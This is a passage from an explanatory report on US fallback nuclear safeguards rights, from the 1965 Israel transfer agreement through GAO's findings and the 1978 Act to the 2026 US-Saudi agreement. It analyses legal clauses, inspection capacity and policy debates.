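- The clause applied only to removals under section 7. If the United States had revived its rights by giving notice, the agreement would not have entitled it to ask for anything.

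The clause also covered Iranian-produced plutonium in the United States. If the Board had found that the IAEA was unable to safeguard that plutonium, the IAEA could have given Iran information about it.

### Who judged whether the IAEA was good enough

American officials told GAO that the United States could reinstate its own safeguards if it concluded that the IAEA was not carrying out its safeguards effectively. Under the Israel and Iran agreements, that conclusion had no legal effect. But GAO found three versions of the wording across US agreements with different countries.

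| American rights are suspended... | Who decides that the suspension is over | Does the officials' claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| while, and to the extent that, IAEA safeguards apply | Nobody in particular | Only if the IAEA has stopped inspecting |
| while, and to the extent that, the United States agrees that the IAEA meets the need | The United States | Yes |
| while the items are on the IAEA's inventory | The Board, if the IAEA cannot safeguard the items | No |

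The officials were right about agreements in which the suspension depended on American consent. Washington could have withdrawn its consent without a Board vote or a notice period. A recipient could have accused the United States of bad faith, but the text would have supported the American position.

Where American rights were suspended while IAEA safeguards applied, American officials would have had to argue that badly applied safeguards did not count as applied. That argument is weak if inspectors are still visiting, but much stronger if the recipient has locked them out. In that case the United States would have been better off than under the Israel agreement, because it would not have needed a decision by the Board. The words "to the extent" could also have let American inspectors cover whatever the IAEA had left out, such as a fuel store that it never visited. But the wording does not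 say who decides how far IAEA safeguards apply, so the recipient's opinion would have counted as much as Washington's.

The Israel and Iran transfer agreements use the inventory wording. Under that wording, American officials could not take a reactor off the inventory by concluding that the IAEA had inspected it badly.

The officials may have been thinking of the right to end the transfer agreement by giving notice. The United States could have done this on its own judgement that the IAEA was ineffective, but the termination would have taken effect only after six months and would have covered all the goods at once. It probably would not have applied to nuclear material under an agreement with the Board's 1973 terms.

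The United States might also have argued that it was freed from its own obligations because an inspectorate that failed to do its job had broken the agreement. This argument has some force, since the IAEA was a party to the agreement and had promised to apply safeguards. But the IAEA had promised to follow its own procedures, which allowed for few or no visits to small facilities. The United States would have had to show that the IAEA had broken those procedures, and showing that they were too weak would not have been enough. In the Iran agreement, the IAEA promised to prevent military use only "so far as it is able", which makes a breach harder to prove.

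Some countries may have had both an agreement for cooperation that left the judgement to the United States and a transfer agreement that tied the suspension to the inventory. The transfer agreement would still have bound the United States, which made its promise there to the IAEA as well as to the recipient.

The Comptroller General also saw the NPT as a complication, because it obliged the United States to support IAEA safeguards. This obligation did not change the wording of any transfer agreement, but it would have made it awkward for the United States to declare unilaterally that IAEA safeguards had failed. GAO asked the responsible agencies to determine when the United States could or would reinstate its own safeguards, but the State Department refused to define the cases in advance.

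Even where the wording favoured the United States, American officials had limited evidence for such a judgement. The State Department said that it had extensive information on the IAEA's system but did not receive the inspection results. In October 1974 the United States had asked the IAEA how it was carrying out safeguards under the transfer agreements. The State Department said that this request was then overtaken by progress on a more general one, for fuller reports to the whole Board. General reports could have shown that the IAEA was short of inspectors, but not necessarily whether it had missed something at a particular reactor. GAO concluded that the United States had too little information to determine how effective the safeguards were.

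### The three events at Nahal Soreq

The three events would have worked differently from one another at the Nahal Soreq reactor, whose fuel shipments could stay open to American inspection for up to 44 days. The dates below are invented, but the rules are those of the 1965 agreement.

Suppose an IAEA inspector had counted the fuel on 1 March 1968 and found several elements missing. The Director General reports this to the Board, which meets on 15 March, finds that Israel has not complied and gives it two months to produce the fuel. By 15 May Israel has not done so, but it still lets the inspectors into the reactor. The IAEA can apply safeguards to everything except the missing elements, so the Board could remove only those from the inventory. American inspectors would then regain the right to inspect the missing fuel, 75 days after the count. They would have no right to search the reactor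 building it disappeared from, because the reactor would still be on the inventory.

If Israel had refused to admit any IAEA inspectors from 1 March, the Board could have treated this only as a violation. It would then again have had to give Israel a reasonable time, and nobody would have inspected the reactor during those weeks. But the Board could also have determined at its 15 March meeting that the IAEA was unable to apply safeguards at Soreq. The reactor and all its fuel would have left the inventory that day. With the AEC's usual three weeks' notice, American inspectors could have asked to visit on 5 April.

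Israel could have asked for arbitration on 16 March. The parties would have had until 15 April to name three arbitrators, who would have had until about 15 May to elect two more. The American rights would have been active throughout, and would have stayed active unless the full tribunal then issued an interim order to put the reactor back on the inventory. If the IAEA had left because of fighting, the Board could have made the same determination, but American inspectors would probably have found it no easier to get in than the IAEA did.

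Finally, if the United States had lost confidence in the IAEA and given notice on 1 March, the agreement would have ended on 1 September, 184 days later. Until then, only the IAEA could have inspected Soreq. From 1 September, the United States could have inspected the reactor, the American fuel and any plutonium produced with them, since the 1965 agreement had no exception for plutonium. The IAEA would have lost its right to inspect any of these. Israel could have caused the same result by giving notice.

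The United States probably lost this option in 1977. The 1975 agreement that replaced the original was to last as long as the agreement for cooperation, which was due to expire on 11 April 1977. Under a protocol signed four days before that date, the 1975 agreement continues until the IAEA has ended safeguards on every item subject to it. The protocol does not mention notice, so Washington could perhaps claim that it can still give notice. But a promise to continue until the last item is released does not fit well with a right to leave on six months' notice, and the Board had decided in 1973 that a notice should not end safeguards on nuclear material.

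In 1989 the IAEA was still applying safeguards under this agreement to the Soreq reactor and to American heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. If the Board had then determined that the IAEA could no longer apply them, the items would presumably have left the inventory as before. American inspectors could have inspected the items only if their rights had survived the end of the agreement for cooperation in 1977.

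## Whether the United States could have resumed inspection

If the Board had taken a reactor off the inventory, the United States would have regained a broad legal right to inspect it. But by the mid-1970s American inspectors were checking almost none of the nuclear material that the United States had supplied, and a government that had just barred IAEA inspectors could also have refused to admit American ones.

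### What the rights allowed

The broader agreements for cooperation also gave the United States several rights that supported inspectors' right of access, according to the AEC staff paper that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed in 1965. The United States could approve a plant's design to make sure inspectors could check it, require the operator to keep satisfactory records, and approve the reprocessing method. These rights covered plutonium made with American goods, any further plutonium made with that plutonium, and so on. They did not let the United States deny a country the use of its plutonium as long as the country kept it under safeguards and used it peacefully.

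GAO's *Assessment of U.S. and International Controls* found that most agreements let the United States demand the goods back after a violation. This power was separate from the fallback rights, and the Israel and Iran transfer agreements had left it in force, so reviving the fallback rights would have added only the records, reports and inspections. The United States could usually also refuse new shipments without proving a violation, because most agreements allowed American exports but did not commit the United States to them.

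A recipient could ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities of material from inspection, but it could not exempt American-supplied material from American safeguards. The American rights were otherwise narrower than the IAEA's. In an NPT country the IAEA inspected all peaceful nuclear material, while American inspectors could generally check only American goods and what came from them. They would have had no right to enter a second reactor that the country had built by copying the American one. Neither inspectorate had authority to search for hidden plants or stockpiles, and the State Department told GAO that bringing back American inspections was unlikely to change this.

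### The American inspection programme before it shrank

In 1965 the AEC drew up its inspection schedule twice a year. It used the IAEA's criteria to decide how often to visit a plant. These included the type of reactor, the kind and amount of nuclear material, and whether the country had a reprocessing plant. For reactors of up to 100 thermal megawatts, the IAEA's formula called for at most six inspections a year. The formula was meant to detect a diversion of 200 grams of plutonium or similar material between visits.

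AEC staff did much of the work in Washington before anyone travelled. They checked the country's reports against their own records and looked closely at processing losses, the small amounts of material that every fuel plant loses in normal operation, because a government could hide a diversion by reporting it as a loss. If a loss was larger than similar plants had reported, the inspectors asked about it on site. At fuel plants they weighed material and took samples back to AEC laboratories. At research centres they also reviewed the experiments to check that none served a military purpose.

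This method depended on regular reports from the recipient. After a transfer, those reports went to the IAEA, so returning American inspectors would have had little recent information to compare.

The programme was fairly large for its time. By GAO's count, the United States carried out about 1,000 bilateral inspections in 28 countries between 1959 and 1976, roughly 60 a year, probably with more in the early years. But most of the places the AEC had inspected by 1965 were research reactors and the plants that made their fuel. Large power reactors were harder to inspect. The AEC staff thought these might require resident inspectors and unannounced visits, and that the number of inspectors would have to grow many times over as nuclear power spread.

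### What was left by the end of 1975

GAO looked at the remaining inspections in two studies. It sent *U.S. International Nuclear Safeguards Rights* to the House Committee on International Relations in February 1976 as a classified report with a public digest. The *Assessment* followed later that year, after the agencies had commented on a draft.

GAO had little evidence on the quality of IAEA inspections. Its auditors read agency records and interviewed officials in Washington and Vienna. They watched American inspectors carry out nine inspections in Italy and visit five facilities in France that came under a separate defence agreement. They saw only one IAEA inspection, of Japanese-owned plutonium stored at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, so they never saw the IAEA inspect in a country that had received American goods. GAO concluded that the United States might be relying on international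 inspections that were not done properly, but it kept the details classified and admitted that its examples might be isolated cases. Government officials refused to give GAO an intelligence briefing on how well international safeguards worked, citing the nature and source of the information and saying they would rather brief the committee directly.

The United States had better evidence on who was doing the inspecting. The table gives GAO's figures for the plutonium and enriched uranium that the United States had supplied to other countries as of 31 December 1975. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had nine member countries at the time and ran its own inspectorate.

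| Who applied safeguards | Plutonium (kg) | Enriched uranium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 378 |
| Euratom | 1,060 | 2,323,662 |
| IAEA, under the NPT | 18 | 540,924 |
| IAEA, under other agreements | 634 | 2,180,724 |
| The recipient country alone, nearly all in Britain | 602 | 202,084 |
| Total | 2,316 | 5,247,772 |

The United States itself was inspecting less than 0.1 per cent of the plutonium and about 0.007 per cent of the uranium. The plutonium it was inspecting came to 2 kilograms, about a quarter of the amount the IAEA now counts as enough for a bomb.

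The fallback rights mattered most for the material that the IAEA inspected outside the NPT, most of which was probably under transfer agreements. That material included 634 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 79 bombs. The United States had kept no inspection rights of its own over Euratom's material.

GAO thought the rights were needed, at a minimum, in case the whole IAEA system collapsed, but that was the emergency the United States was least able to handle. It would have had to go from inspecting 2 kilograms of plutonium to more than 650, and from 378 kilograms of enriched uranium to 2.7 million. These weights somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, because the number of visits depends more on the number and type of plants. Even so, the United States would have needed an inspection service about the size of the IAEA's, which had 45 inspectors.

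Resuming inspections in one small country would have been much easier than in Japan. In the mid-1970s the United States still had inspectors working in Italy and France, and it had the instruments and laboratories it used for its own plants. It could probably have sent a team to a reactor the size of Nahal Soreq within weeks. Inspecting Japan's large power stations would have required far more people, some of them living near the plants.

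### How much Washington knew about IAEA inspections

American officials would also have needed a reason to think that the IAEA was failing, and GAO found that their sources of information were nearly all indirect. For example, officials who visited foreign plants on other business sometimes noticed IAEA seals and cameras in use, and American laboratories analysed samples that IAEA inspectors had taken. American officials could observe the IAEA's inspections inside the United States directly, but nobody had analysed those inspections in detail. The IAEA had given the United States the results of an inspection only once, with the consent of the country concerned.

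Inspection results might not have settled the matter. GAO quotes a study by the consultants R. J. Barber Associates, which argued that an international inspector was unlikely ever to witness a diversion. The inspector would find accounts that did not match, a broken camera, or officials who kept raising procedural obstacles. The government could blame human error, mechanical failure or normal processing losses, and might well be right. The consultants expected the IAEA to be very hesitant to accuse anyone publicly on such evidence. American officials who wanted to accuse the IAEA of missing a diversion would have had even less evidence.

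The agencies thought GAO was too pessimistic. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's work on foreign safeguards when Congress abolished the AEC, said that American and foreign experts expected the IAEA to detect diversions in time. The State Department argued that IAEA safeguards were valuable even if nobody could measure exactly how effective they were. Such safeguards can still deter cheating, because a government considering it does not know how good the inspectors are either. But the uncertainty makes it harder for a supplier to decide whether to resume its own inspections. In February 1972 a panel that the Secretary of State had set up concluded that weak safeguards would probably be worse than none, because they would give a false sense of security, but the United States could not easily tell whether the IAEA's safeguards were weak.

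GAO recommended that the United States ask for IAEA inspection reports on American-supplied facilities, with the inspected country's consent, and that supplier countries be allowed to watch some IAEA inspections. The State Department replied that other governments would not accept either proposal. It said there were equally effective ways to evaluate the IAEA but did not name them.

### Why GAO advised against going back to bilateral inspection

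GAO concluded that resuming American inspections was not a viable alternative to strengthening the IAEA's. It explained that the United States had given up most bilateral inspections because a single inspectorate brought savings, American inspectors could not assure Washington about goods from other suppliers, and other countries might not have trusted American inspections of close American allies. American officials added that even threatening to resume US inspections would have had major political repercussions.

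The United States could probably also have afforded to resume inspection. The IAEA budgeted $4.8 million for safeguards in 1975, and the United States expected to export about $10 billion worth of nuclear goods between 1976 and 1978. Doubling the IAEA's safeguards budget would have cost it a tiny fraction of those sales. Money would not have solved every problem, though. Host countries could reject individual inspectors, and some approved fewer than the IAEA wanted. Some of the IAEA's recruits had little practical experience of nuclear plants, and some of those left after a few years.

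GAO still thought the rights had some value. In the same report it urged Congress to prohibit further large exports through international organisations unless the United States kept its own rights as a fallback. The two recommendations are consistent if the rights were insurance against a failure in one or two countries. If the IAEA had collapsed, the rights would have been of little use unless the United States had also kept enough trained inspectors in reserve, which would have used up much of the saving from the transfers.

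### Finding American material in 2011

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, returned to the subject in September 2011. Its report *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported that the responsible agencies had no complete, current inventory of American nuclear material abroad. Most agreements for cooperation required partners to report what they held if the United States asked, but the agencies had not asked systematically.

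US agencies had tried once to trace all the highly enriched uranium, after Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, in 1992 to report where it was. The agencies verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500. Their estimates matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in another 8 the partner did not reply in time. The NRC had only 90 days to do the work, so the remaining 16,000 or so kilograms were not necessarily missing. But officials told GAO that nobody had completed the accounting in the eighteen years since.

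The government's main database recorded exports well, but it did not track where the material went afterwards or whether a reactor had used it. If GAO's 1975 figures came from similar records, they are a more reliable measure of what the United States had shipped than of what each country still held.

By 2011 the United States compared its records with those of five partners every year, and it exchanged details for each facility with only one of them. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the report for all 27 members of Euratom was one page. Australia, a major uranium exporter, compared records with all its partners each year. The Department of Energy objected that detailed exchanges would be burdensome because they would have to go both ways, with the United States reporting on hundreds of facilities that held Australian material and Australia on a few that held American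 material. The agencies also said that annual comparisons with all partners were unnecessary.

The agencies argued that IAEA inspections gave them some assurance that partners were accounting for their material. But IAEA inspectors did not check material by country of origin, so they could not tell American uranium from anyone else's. Under the 1960s transfer agreements, the IAEA had kept a list of the American items. If American inspection rights had revived in an NPT country in 2011, American inspectors might have had to ask that country which of its material they were entitled to see. The agencies may have improved their records since then.

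### Getting into the country

The AEC staff designed safeguards for the case in which a government diverted material with the help of the people who ran the plant. But American inspectors depended on that government and those people to let them in. The inspectors arranged each visit through the embassy and the national atomic energy authority, and worked alongside the plant's staff. They had no authority to pursue or recover missing material.

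If Israel had shut the IAEA out of Nahal Soreq to hide a diversion, and the Board had then taken the reactor off the inventory, Israel would have been legally obliged to admit American inspectors. But it would have had the same reason to keep them out, since they would have counted the same fuel elements.

A government that refused the IAEA might still have admitted Americans, perhaps because it objected specifically to international inspectors, as India did at Tarapur, or because it needed American fuel. The United States had supplied about 70 per cent of the world's reactors by 1976, and a country that could not refuel its power stations would soon have felt the effects. This pressure was weakening, however, because countries could also buy from the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Sweden, Canada and Britain. It would have been weakest against a government that already had enough material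 for a bomb and cared more about the bomb than about electricity.

If the government had refused an American demand to inspect, it would have broken a promise made directly to the United States, which could then have ended supplies and demanded its goods back without any further decision by the Board. ERDA officials told GAO that the United States and other countries could respond to a violation with diplomatic, economic or military measures. But they could have taken most of these measures over the original diversion. The demand to inspect would mainly have added a second, clearer test of whether the government was hiding something.

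The right of return also depended on the other country's consent. GAO noted that it was unclear how the IAEA would recover material it had supplied if a country refused to return it, and the United States would have had the same problem. Even if a country was willing, the American programme that collected nuclear material from abroad could accept it only if the United States had an approved way to dispose of it. In 2011 programme officials told GAO that about 12,400 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad were not eligible for return, including more than 10,000 kilograms in reactor fuel from Germany, France and Japan. The United States could presumably have relaxed these rules in an emergency, but it would still have needed somewhere to put the fuel.

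Consent would have been much easier to get if the IAEA had failed for reasons that were not the country's fault, such as a shortage of money or staff. Between 1994 and 2010, friendly governments let American teams make 55 visits to check how well their countries protected nuclear material from theft, although the agreements for cooperation gave the teams no specific right of access for this purpose. The teams found that security met international guidelines only about half the time.

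Strained relations with Washington did not always keep inspectors out. Indonesia, for example, received the AEC's inspector well at its research reactor in January 1965, according to the AEC. But Indonesia was complying with its agreement and had nothing to hide at that reactor.

Taiwan was probably where the United States was most likely to need the rights and be able to use them. The IAEA expelled Taiwan in 1971 but kept inspecting there. If member countries had pressed the IAEA to stop, Taiwan would have had good reason to welcome American inspectors, because its agreement for cooperation covered American supplies for both research and power reactors until 2014. If one of the parties had revived the rights by giving six months' notice, the United States would have had time to recruit and train inspectors before the IAEA left.

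## Gaps in the rights and the rules adopted since 1978

In the mid-1970s the United States had no fallback rights over goods exported through an international organisation, and it could not be sure of its rights under expired agreements for cooperation. Congress partly closed both gaps in 1978.

### Supplies through Euratom and the IAEA

A country without its own agreement for cooperation could still get American reactors and fuel as a member of Euratom or the IAEA, which both had agreements. The US Comptroller General, who heads GAO, reported in 1976 that the United States had reserved no right to ask for these goods back or to apply its own safeguards to them if Euratom or IAEA safeguards stopped.

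Euratom was by far the larger case. At the end of 1975 its members held nearly half of the American-supplied plutonium and enriched uranium abroad. The nine governments that received the goods also belonged to the body that inspected them. Washington had accepted this because it wanted to support European integration and saw Euratom as an authority above its member states. Euratom did have some powers that the IAEA lacked, such as placing a plant under an administrator appointed jointly with the country concerned, or withdrawing nuclear material from the plant.

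American officials had little way of checking how well Euratom did the work. The two sides had set up a joint technical group for this purpose, but according to GAO, by early 1976 it had not met since 1970. IAEA inspectors could not check either, except in Denmark, because the agreement that would let them verify Euratom's findings was not yet in operation. If Euratom's inspections had failed in West Germany, neither the IAEA nor the United States would have had a right to step in.

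Until 1974, the United States had used its agreement with the IAEA to supply only small quantities of material for research projects. That year it agreed to use the same agreement to supply Mexico and Yugoslavia with power reactors and enrichment services for their fuel, because neither country had its own agreement for cooperation.

The omission may have looked harmless because both countries had joined the NPT, which meant the IAEA was to inspect all their peaceful nuclear material. But they had made their promises to the IAEA, so if one had broken its promise, the IAEA could have asked for the goods back under its Statute, while Washington could only have argued its case on the Board. If the IAEA itself had collapsed, no other body would have had a claim to the reactors.

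An ERDA official testified in February 1975 that ERDA did not intend to sell reactors through the IAEA to any other country. The Comptroller General wanted a formal ban, which seems reasonable because one official's statement of intent would not have bound the next administration.

### Goods that outlasted their agreements

Agreements for cooperation ran for a fixed number of years, but a reactor or a stock of plutonium could easily outlast them. In December 1975, eight countries whose agreements had expired still held small amounts of American enriched uranium or plutonium. The material remained under international safeguards, but it was less clear whether the United States still had fallback rights of its own.

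American officials maintained that their safeguards rights continued indefinitely. The agreements did not say so, and the Comptroller General pointed out that a foreign government could argue that the rights ended when its agreement expired. Both positions are plausible. The United States had supplied the material on condition that it could check how the recipient used it, and that condition would mean little if it lapsed with the agreement. But the governments had chosen an expiry date and had not exempted the inspection rights from it.

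The United States was worried enough about losing its rights under an expired agreement with Greece that, in July 1974, the two governments exchanged notes confirming that the agreement's safeguards and guarantees would stay in effect until a new one came into force. This protected the United States in Greece, but it may have weakened its position elsewhere, because another government could have asked why the notes were necessary if the rights continued anyway.

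The State Department raised a similar objection to ERDA's plans for stricter wording in new agreements, such as an express ban on nuclear explosives, because specific language in new agreements might weaken the language in existing ones. A clause extending American rights after an agreement expired would have carried the same risk, but leaving the question open was also risky because ten more agreements were due to expire within five years. The Comptroller General recommended that the agencies seek an understanding with every partner that the rights had no end date.

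The doubt also affected the transfer agreements. If a transfer agreement outlasted the agreement for cooperation, as Israel's did in 1977, the United States might have no rights left to revive when the IAEA stopped applying safeguards.

### What Congress required in 1978

In March 1978, Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which rewrote section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act to require every new agreement for cooperation to meet a list of conditions. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, lists nine. Two of them deal directly with the problem of fallback.

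Section 123a(1), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the recipient to guarantee that safeguards will continue on the goods "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of the recipient. The guarantee holds "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", even if either side terminates or suspends the agreement. It covers the goods and any plutonium made with them. If a country received a reactor in the tenth year of a thirty-year agreement and ran it for sixty years, the guarantee would still apply for the forty years after the agreement ended.

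Section 123a(4) gives the United States the right to demand the return of the goods, and any plutonium or similar material made with them, if the recipient sets off a nuclear explosive or "terminates or abrogates an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards". This includes peaceful nuclear explosions, which some countries had interpreted the older promise not to use the goods for military purposes as allowing.

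These conditions resolved most of the doubt about expiry, at least for new agreements. They also applied to any new agreement with a group of nations, so the next Euratom agreement would have to include the guarantee. For a country that bought through the IAEA, export licensing gave some further protection. Every significant export needs a licence, and the recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on it and promise not to use it for explosives. But the licensing criteria that Kerr and Nikitin list do not include an American right to take over inspections, which the Comptroller General had asked Congress to require.

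The Act directed the President to renegotiate existing agreements but did not itself change them. Euratom was the hardest case, mainly because its members did not want to give the United States a veto over reprocessing. Congress let exports to Euratom continue for two years during the talks, and successive presidents then extended the permission one year at a time until the mid-1990s.

A more basic gap is that Section 123a(1) requires the recipient to maintain safeguards but does not specify who would carry out the inspections. If the IAEA withdrew, the recipient would still have to provide the United States with safeguards of some kind, but American inspectors would have a right to enter only if the negotiators had written it into the agreement.

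The right of return in section 123a(4) is also narrow. A government would clearly trigger it by testing a bomb or formally ending its IAEA agreement. A government that kept the agreement in force but locked the inspectors out might not, since it is open to argument whether this would count as abrogating the agreement. The right would not apply if the IAEA had to leave because of a war or a lack of money. It would not apply even to a diversion that the Board had formally condemned, as long as the recipient had neither tested a bomb nor left its safeguards agreement.

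The older agreements could be stronger on this point, since most of them let the United States demand its goods back for non-compliance in general. The 1978 rule is a minimum, so negotiators can still agree on a wider right. The President may also go below the minimum by exempting an agreement from any of the nine conditions, if he finds that including that condition would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger national defence. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution in favour, whereas an ordinary one takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it.

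### Replacement safeguards in later agreements

Under the 1960s transfer agreements, the United States already had a set of rights to fall back on if the IAEA's safeguards stopped. The later texts in the table below, at least in their main clauses, instead require the two sides to arrange replacement safeguards.

| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer agreement with Israel, 1965 | The IAEA is unable to apply safeguards to an item | The Board | The suspended American rights revive |
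| Agreement with Euratom, 1995 | IAEA safeguards agreements stop operating | Nobody in particular | Replacement safeguards of equivalent effectiveness and coverage |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, since 2005 | IAEA safeguards are no longer possible | The IAEA | Supplier and recipient work out verification measures; if the recipient refuses them, it should let the supplier take the goods back |
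| Agreement with India, 2007 | IAEA safeguards are no longer possible | The IAEA | The two governments should consult and agree on verification measures |
| Agreement with the United Arab Emirates, 2009 | The IAEA is not applying safeguards, or will not be | Either government may raise it | The two governments must immediately arrange equivalent safeguards, with the IAEA or between themselves |

The Euratom agreement gave the United States a say if safeguards lapsed. It had previously had none, which had troubled GAO. By 1995 a complete lapse was also less likely, because the IAEA had begun verifying Euratom's findings in the late 1970s and one inspectorate would normally remain if the other stopped.

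The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a body of 48 states that export nuclear goods and coordinate their conditions of sale. The fallback rule in its non-binding guidelines is still the only one in the table that itself sets out what should happen if the recipient rejects the supplier's proposals. A recipient that objects to foreign inspectors can keep them out, but it is then expected to give up the goods, which gives the supplier some bargaining power.

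The Emirati clause is the easiest to trigger. Suppose IAEA inspectors had not visited an American-supplied reactor for a year, and the Board had done nothing. Under the Emirati agreement, American officials could raise the matter themselves, and both governments would then have to arrange a replacement. Under the Indian agreement, they would have to wait for the IAEA to decide that safeguards were no longer possible. Regular but poor inspections would be a harder case under both, as they were under the Israel agreement.

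The word "equivalent" in the Euratom and Emirati agreements also stops a recipient from offering a token annual visit as replacement safeguards. But equivalent safeguards need trained inspectors, instruments and accounting records, and no clause of this kind obliges the supplier to keep them.

The Emirates also accepted commitments that made a fallback less likely to be needed. They gave up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment now known as the gold standard. They also agreed to the Additional Protocol, an IAEA agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places where a government has declared no nuclear material. In return, the United States promised not to give any other Middle Eastern country better terms. If it does, the Emirates can ask for talks on amending their agreement.

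### The dispute over fallback safeguards in India

India had tested nuclear weapons, had never joined the NPT and kept some of its reactors for military use. It therefore could not meet section 123's condition that the IAEA inspect all of a partner's peaceful nuclear activities. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006 to let the President exempt India from this condition. The exemption did not cover the guarantee of lasting safeguards or the right of return.

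In the 1960s India wanted American rather than international inspectors at its Tarapur power station. But in August 2006 Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament that India would accept no verification beyond its agreement with the IAEA, and that American inspectors would not be roaming around Indian nuclear facilities. His government was responding to domestic critics who feared that Washington would use the US-India nuclear deal to look into India's weapons programme.

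Congress wanted more certainty, so the Hyde Act required the President to obtain suitable assurance that, if the IAEA could not carry out safeguards, other arrangements consistent with section 123a(1) would be in place quickly. Indian officials replied, correctly, that an American law could not bind India. The duty fell on the President, and it would affect India only as far as American negotiators could get it into the agreement.

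The negotiators settled on Article 10.4, the clause in the table. It let the Indian government say that it had accepted no American inspections, and the American government say that the agreement covered a loss of IAEA safeguards. American critics objected that the clause gave either government a veto, because it said the two should consult and agree. They also worried about a passage that allowed India to take "corrective measures", which neither government defined, if foreign fuel supplies were interrupted. If these measures included taking a reactor out of IAEA safeguards, the fallback clause would have applied just when the two governments were already quarrelling over fuel.

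Supporters of the deal could point to the guarantee elsewhere in Article 10 that American goods would stay under safeguards permanently. If India rejected every proposal for replacement safeguards, it would eventually breach that guarantee, and the United States could end cooperation and ask for its goods back. This remedy would be slow because the agreement requires consultations first. The United States would also have to pay a fair price for what it took back. If Washington cited a violation of IAEA safeguards as its reason for ending the agreement, a crucial factor would be whether the IAEA Board had found India in non-compliance.

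The critics were right that Article 10.4 requires talks but provides for no American inspection if they fail. India's position was still understandable, because American inspectors would have represented a government that had spent decades trying to restrain India's nuclear programme. Congress approved the agreement in a separate law, which President Bush signed on 8 October 2008.

The clause has had little to apply to since then. No American company had sold India a reactor under the agreement by September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for tighter controls on nuclear weapons.

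### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement for cooperation in July 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Earlier negotiations had stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both conditions and sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August.

The agreement is to run for thirty years. It would allow enrichment of American-supplied uranium in Saudi Arabia only if both governments agree in writing after a joint two-year study. The limit would be 5 per cent, the level that most power reactors use. The limit could rise to 20 per cent after a second study, and most of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium is already done by that point. President Trump has said that the agreement does not allow enrichment, which is true only in that it does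 not yet authorise any.

Two classified side letters accompany the agreement. Press reports suggest that one or both deal with a "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. According to the reports, if the study rules out such a plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment itself or find another supplier after ten years.

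#### What the bilateral safeguards agreement covers

A second agreement, signed at the same time, takes the place of the Additional Protocol. Both governments call it a bilateral safeguards agreement, but the IAEA would apply it, not American inspectors as under the bilateral safeguards of the 1950s. The IAEA's Board must approve it before any cooperation begins. It resembles the 1960s transfer agreements in these respects.

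It adds to the IAEA safeguards that Saudi Arabia already has to accept as a member of the NPT. The additions apply only at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. The Arms Control Association, which has read the text, describes these main terms:

- Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of the covered sites and describe the use and contents of each building on them.
- It must report its imports of American nuclear goods and their location, and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. The first reports are due within 180 days, with updates every year.
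- IAEA inspectors may visit a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there, and may take environmental samples.
- If a visit does not resolve an IAEA question, the two governments must consult the IAEA at once about how to resolve it.

The last rule does not appear to let inspectors go to another site to find the answer. Under the Additional Protocol, they could ask to visit a place that Saudi Arabia had never declared. The new agreement probably would not cover mines and mills that Saudi Arabia ran on its own, either.

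The President did not exempt the Saudi agreement from any section 123 condition, so it has to include the guarantee of lasting safeguards and the right of return. The Arms Control Association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize a black-box plant if relations broke down. A seizure alone would not meet either statutory trigger for return, because Saudi Arabia could take the plant without ending its IAEA agreement or testing a nuclear device. Unless the negotiators agreed on a wider right than the law requires, the United States would have to rely on other remedies.

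#### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue mainly that Saudi Arabia will build a nuclear industry anyway. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said the deal keeps China and Russia from building it, according to *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. As a senator, Rubio wrote a bill with Edward Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and forgo enrichment. Senator John Cornyn, another Republican, argued that the IAEA would monitor the Saudi programme closely and notice anything unusual.

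The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory. In September he said that Saudi Arabia was preparing to give the IAEA something close to the Additional Protocol on some points (Murphy 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). His opinion carries weight because his inspectors would do the work, although he also has reason to welcome any new access.

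Critics of the agreement are concerned about what inspectors would not be able to see. Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley, who introduced a resolution to block it, named the gold standard and the Additional Protocol as the two missing safeguards, according to Gulf News' *2 US senators move to block Saudi nuclear deal*. Cornyn's argument is fairly strong for diversion from a covered site, where inspectors could arrive within a day. It is much weaker for a secret enrichment plant elsewhere, the case the Additional Protocol was designed for. Centrifuges can fit in a small building, and Saudi Arabia would gain experience with enrichment even if the black box kept the machines themselves out of reach.

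Critics also doubt that Saudi intentions are purely civilian. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible if Iran developed a bomb. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that an American intelligence assessment in September 2026 concluded that Riyadh had not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The administration's proliferation assessment described the crown prince's statements as concerning but gave more weight to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to the NPT.

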